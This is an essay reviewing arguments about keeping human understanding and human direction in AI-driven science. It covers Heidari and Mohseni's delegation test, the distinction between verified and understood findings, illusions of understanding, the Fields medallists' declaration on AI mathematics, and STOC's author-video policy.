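Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about human understanding. It is valuable in itself, it lets a community foresee and correct failures, and a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't really decide its own course. The second reason is the weakest here, because it matters less as AI becomes more reliable. They accept this, and say that if people could verify that AI was both reliable and aligned with human aims, only the other two reasons would matter as much as before.

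Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even if an AI is always right, people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A team might ask which compound best reduces scarring in mice, and get a correct answer, when it should have asked about patients. But a helpful AI would point this out. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) notes that today's agents routinely ask good clarifying questions, but still maintains that posing the problem is the scientist's job because it is part of doing science. That is closer to a definition than an argument, and someone who wants only the cure may not mind if the process no longer counts as science.

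Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from their principle. Under *human understanding*, researchers may delegate a task only if the scientific community will still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results without relying on the AI, now and in later generations. Under *human direction*, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Patients, funders and the public should have authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.

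### One drug candidate, phase by phase

Suppose a university team wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. An AI scientist reads the literature, proposes a target, screens 3,000 compounds with a robot, finds one that halves scarring in mice, and drafts the paper. Every step is correct. The table applies Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations to this project.

| Phase | What the AI may do | What people must do |
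|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggest targets and compounds | Choose which to pursue, with a named researcher who gives reasons and can refuse the AI's proposal |
| Choosing the method | Propose tests and criticise the team's choice | Understand a test well enough to judge whether it fits the problem |
| Running experiments | Operate the robot and process the data | Keep the skill to do and check the work, which trainees first learn without AI |
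| Validation | Repeat analyses, find errors and fix them | Understand any correction that affects the result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | Decide what the mouse result means and answer for it |
| Writing | Expand and polish an argument the authors have worked out | Work out the argument and defend every claim |
| Review by others | Check statistics and references, and replicate the work | Judge the central argument, with a reviewer whose name the editor knows |

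This leaves the AI much autonomy. Nobody has to approve each of the 3,000 tests, because a drug screen requires understanding mostly for choosing the test and interpreting the result, not for moving liquid between plates. The division of work between humans and AI would be different in other fields. Heidari and Mohseni give the example of ethnography, in which the researcher's relationship with the people studied is the method, so handing it to an AI would change the research.

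The team has the most work to do when interpreting results. Suppose the AI reports that the compound works by blocking a particular signal between cells. If the researchers simply repeat this, they are passing on testimony, even though it is true. To meet the test, they would have to explain which results favour that mechanism over others, such as a general effect on the immune system. Patients should have a say in questions of direction, such as whether a drug that slows scarring but causes constant nausea is worth developing.

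Nobody can see whether a scientist formed an interpretation before or after asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore treat forming it first as good practice, and rely for verification on examiners, grant panels and reviewers, who can ask researchers to defend their work without AI.

They disclose that Claude suggested the wording of their own paper's two-part test and identified four of the main objections, while Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the result themselves.

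The test is harder to apply to one laboratory than the table suggests, because it is about what the whole community can do. If one team lets an AI design all its experiments, hundreds of others still know how to design theirs, so the team seems to pass. But if every team reasons this way, the community loses the skill even though no team has failed the test. The rules for trainees are the best protection against this, since they apply to everyone who enters the field.

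### Verified and understood findings

AI may produce correct results faster than people can make sense of them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is *verified* when people have checked that it is correct by a method their field accepts, such as replication or a formal proof checker. It is *understood* when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. A drug that passes its trials before anyone knows how it works is verified but not understood. The same is true of many of the theorems OpenAI released in October with Lean proofs, at least until mathematicians have worked through them.

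Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

1. A paper that reports an AI's finding states whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. A paper that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for work that explains verified findings, and universities give credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many others depend on, or that affect judgements about human ends.

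The order of work matters because understanding can fall further behind verification each year. Suppose a field verifies 1,000 findings in the first year and has enough people to understand 300 of them. If AI doubles the number of new findings each year while the number of people stays the same, the share of all findings to date that people understand drops from 30% to 20% in the second year and 13% in the third.

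The rule about dependence could also lose its value quickly. If a fraction *q* of findings are understood, and a paper relies on *n* findings chosen independently, the chance that all of them are understood is *qⁿ*. With *q* at 90% and *n* at 10, that chance is only 35%. About two-thirds of papers would carry a warning, and readers would probably start to ignore it. A warning would be more useful if it named the finding that isn't understood and described what would follow if that finding were wrong.

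### Which replies to the objections hold?

**Insisting on understanding could delay a cure, and people would die in the meantime.** Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern what scientists record as *understood*, not what doctors may use, so patients could take the lung drug once it passed its trials, as they already take lithium. This is a good answer for existing treatments, but it doesn't help people whose treatment nobody has found yet. If a funder can afford ten projects and uses three to explain drugs that already work, it can fund three fewer searches for new ones. Explanations are often worth the money because they help scientists predict side effects or find a better drug, but they would be less valuable if an AI did both better than people.

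Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies do not remove this drawback. They also allow an exception for urgent needs, in which AI may take over even the investigation and interpretation. The stakes must be exceptional, those affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose the exception, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People still control the direction of the research throughout. In an epidemic, a democratic decision might take longer than the research, so a legislature would probably have to set the terms in advance. This is the paper's largest concession, because ordinary research also has lives at stake, even if they are less visible.

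**Scientists already rely on experts they can't check.** A biologist may trust a statistician's method without understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone in the community still understands the method, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's result, the community has a gap in its knowledge. This reply holds against an AI that gives answers without explaining them. It is much weaker against an AI that explains its results well enough for a few specialists to understand them, because those specialists then fill the gap. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with an AI's help.

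**AI could count as a member of the community.** If an AI can explain and criticise claims, perhaps its understanding should count. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that if only an AI understood a claim, people couldn't contest what they depend on. This follows from their principle, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the understanding must be human. They concede more on whether AI could help direct science. Today's AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and can't be sanctioned as scientists can. But if a future system could answer for its claims, Heidari and Mohseni say it would be hard to deny that system membership, and the wider community would have to decide how to share the direction of science with it.

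An AI that knew our values perfectly could choose research questions better than a funding committee. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an AI that predicts an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. This reply depends less than the others on any weakness in AI, and it holds for large choices, such as how much to spend on lung disease rather than dementia. It is less convincing for most research, since scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from those affected. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge this and want more inclusive deliberation, with routine choices left to AI under standards that people set. Until that deliberation exists, a patient group might reasonably prefer an AI that predicts its wishes accurately to a committee that does not consult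 it.

One objection is that science is always losing understanding. Few researchers, for example, can do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when scientists gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the software's makers. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding, and can also take over the checking that would have exposed mistakes. Their example is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI's proof may have no strategy that any person understands.

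The difference is real, but how much understanding science will lose is an empirical question. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, without having saved significant time. The lower detection rate among Polish endoscopists also suggests that using AI can weaken people's skills. Both results concern individuals and don't show that a whole profession has lost a skill.

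### Believing that one understands

People can reliably label something "understood" only if they can tell whether they understand it. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI makes this harder. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: an Oracle that digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate that generates data in place of human participants or other sources, a Quant that analyses data too complex for people, and an Arbiter that judges papers. In all four roles, scientists may trust the AI as a superhuman colleague and fall into one of three illusions.

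Researchers under the *illusion of explanatory depth* think they understand something better than they do. For example, if a model predicts with 97% accuracy which compounds reduce scarring, the lung team might think they know what causes the scarring. Under the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, researchers think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Under the *illusion of objectivity*, they think the AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

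Most of the evidence for the first illusion comes from studies of people who are not scientists. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations, and students who use AI to answer test questions, also overestimate what they know. Scientists probably do the same, but Messeri and Crockett present this as a risk and did not measure it.

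They also expect the illusions to persist as models improve, and perhaps to grow as AI becomes more convincing. If so, Heidari and Mohseni's labels can't be based on authors' sincere reports. A team that has read the AI's fluent account of its lung drug may honestly but mistakenly label the finding "understood". Someone would discover the mistake only by asking the team to explain a result the account didn't cover.

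Messeri and Crockett share Bisht and colleagues' worry that AI will narrow research, and compare the loss of variety to planting a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. That danger remains even if each answer is correct, because a correct answer to one question does not reveal the questions nobody asked. Better AI might reduce the danger, for instance by varying its assumptions, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest.

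### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematics has come closest to having an oracle. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8, 2026. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems was only ever a means to conceptual understanding.

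The signatories explain that, until recently, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI can provide the solution without anyone having the insight. The signatories fear that with so many true-or-false answers arriving, nobody will be left to do the slower work of discussing and simplifying, and ideas will stop passing from one mathematician to another.

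This worry is most concrete for students. Supervisors often choose problems because solving them builds skill. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science, who says that OpenAI's model has "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. If AI solves the training problems first, the profession could lose the skill they build. Heidari and Mohseni call keeping such skill capability retention.

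More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, but some mathematicians disagree with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks a "village" of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

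Heidari and Mohseni could agree, since they too define understanding as something a community shares. The disagreement is about whether such a community will form. People wrote the proof of the classification over decades, so each part had specialists before the whole was finished. An AI's proof may have no specialists when it is finished, and a mathematician who spends two years explaining it may get little credit. Paying for that work, as Heidari and Mohseni propose, would address much of the signatories' concern without slowing AI down.

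De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to leave mathematics "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. People still play chess although computers are far better at it, which supports the idea that understanding has value of its own. But a society may gladly let people pursue an activity for its own sake without paying thousands of them to do it, so the case for public funding needs the other reasons too.

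### Should AI go where people can't follow?

*The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* raises the opposite worry, that AI may miss major breakthroughs if it can explore only hypotheses that people can understand. The paper compares scientists who rely on AI strategies they don't fully understand to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He adopted strategies from the program AlphaZero, such as advancing the edge pawns early, without reconstructing the reasoning behind them. The paper expects near-total automation to suit fields with quick experimental feedback, such as materials science and molecular biology, while people stay more closely involved in medicine and the social sciences.

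It also tries to express the cost of involving people as a formula. If *T*ₕ is the time a research cycle takes people, *T*ₘ the time it takes a machine, and *C* the time they lose in coordinating, the time for the two together is

*T*ₕ₊ₘ = *T*ₕ + *T*ₘ + *C*

On this view, the team is worthwhile when *T*ₕ₊ₘ is less than both *T*ₕ and *T*ₘ. But under this formula that is impossible unless *C* is negative, because the team's time includes all of the human's time and all of the machine's. A fair comparison would count only the time each spends on its part of the work. Even then, the formula would measure only speed, while Heidari and Mohseni care about whether anyone understands the result.

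The two positions are closer than they look. Heidari and Mohseni let AI propose any hypothesis, and they accept findings that are verified but not yet understood. The closed-loop paper calls for people to remain a checkpoint and keep discovery tied to human priorities. They disagree about findings that no person will ever understand. Read strictly, Heidari and Mohseni's test forbids delegating research that leads to such a finding, but nobody can know at the start of a project whether people will be able to understand its result. It would be more practical to let the AI explore and apply the test only to the claims it produces. A permanently unexplained material could then be used in batteries after thorough testing, though it would be unwise to build a whole field on it.

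No one knows how much science would lose by requiring human understanding. The closed-loop paper acknowledges that AI's best-known successes, in games and protein structure, have not produced new fundamental laws of nature. Both the paper's case and the case against it depend on what might happen, since AI might make new discoveries and people might lose understanding.

### Explaining the work on video

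STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already testing a rule of this kind. Authors submitting to the 2027 meeting may use AI freely if they disclose any substantial use. But they must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference requires this because AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

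STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but an author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but if they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits. A correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because nobody explained it well. The paper is already public, though, so other researchers can still use the theorem. The authors lose only a place at a meeting meant to help people learn from one another.

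The rule seems practical. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members.

A recorded talk, though, gives only some evidence that an author understands the work. The author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and viewers can't ask questions. The format also favours confident speakers. Live questioning would reveal more about whether authors can defend a proof or see where it might fail. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao and other mathematicians want stronger oral defences for students. Heidari and Mohseni recommend having doctoral students carry out analyses live and criticise work they have not seen before. A conference could do something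 similar on a small scale by choosing papers at random and questioning their authors for ten minutes each, with no AI in the room.
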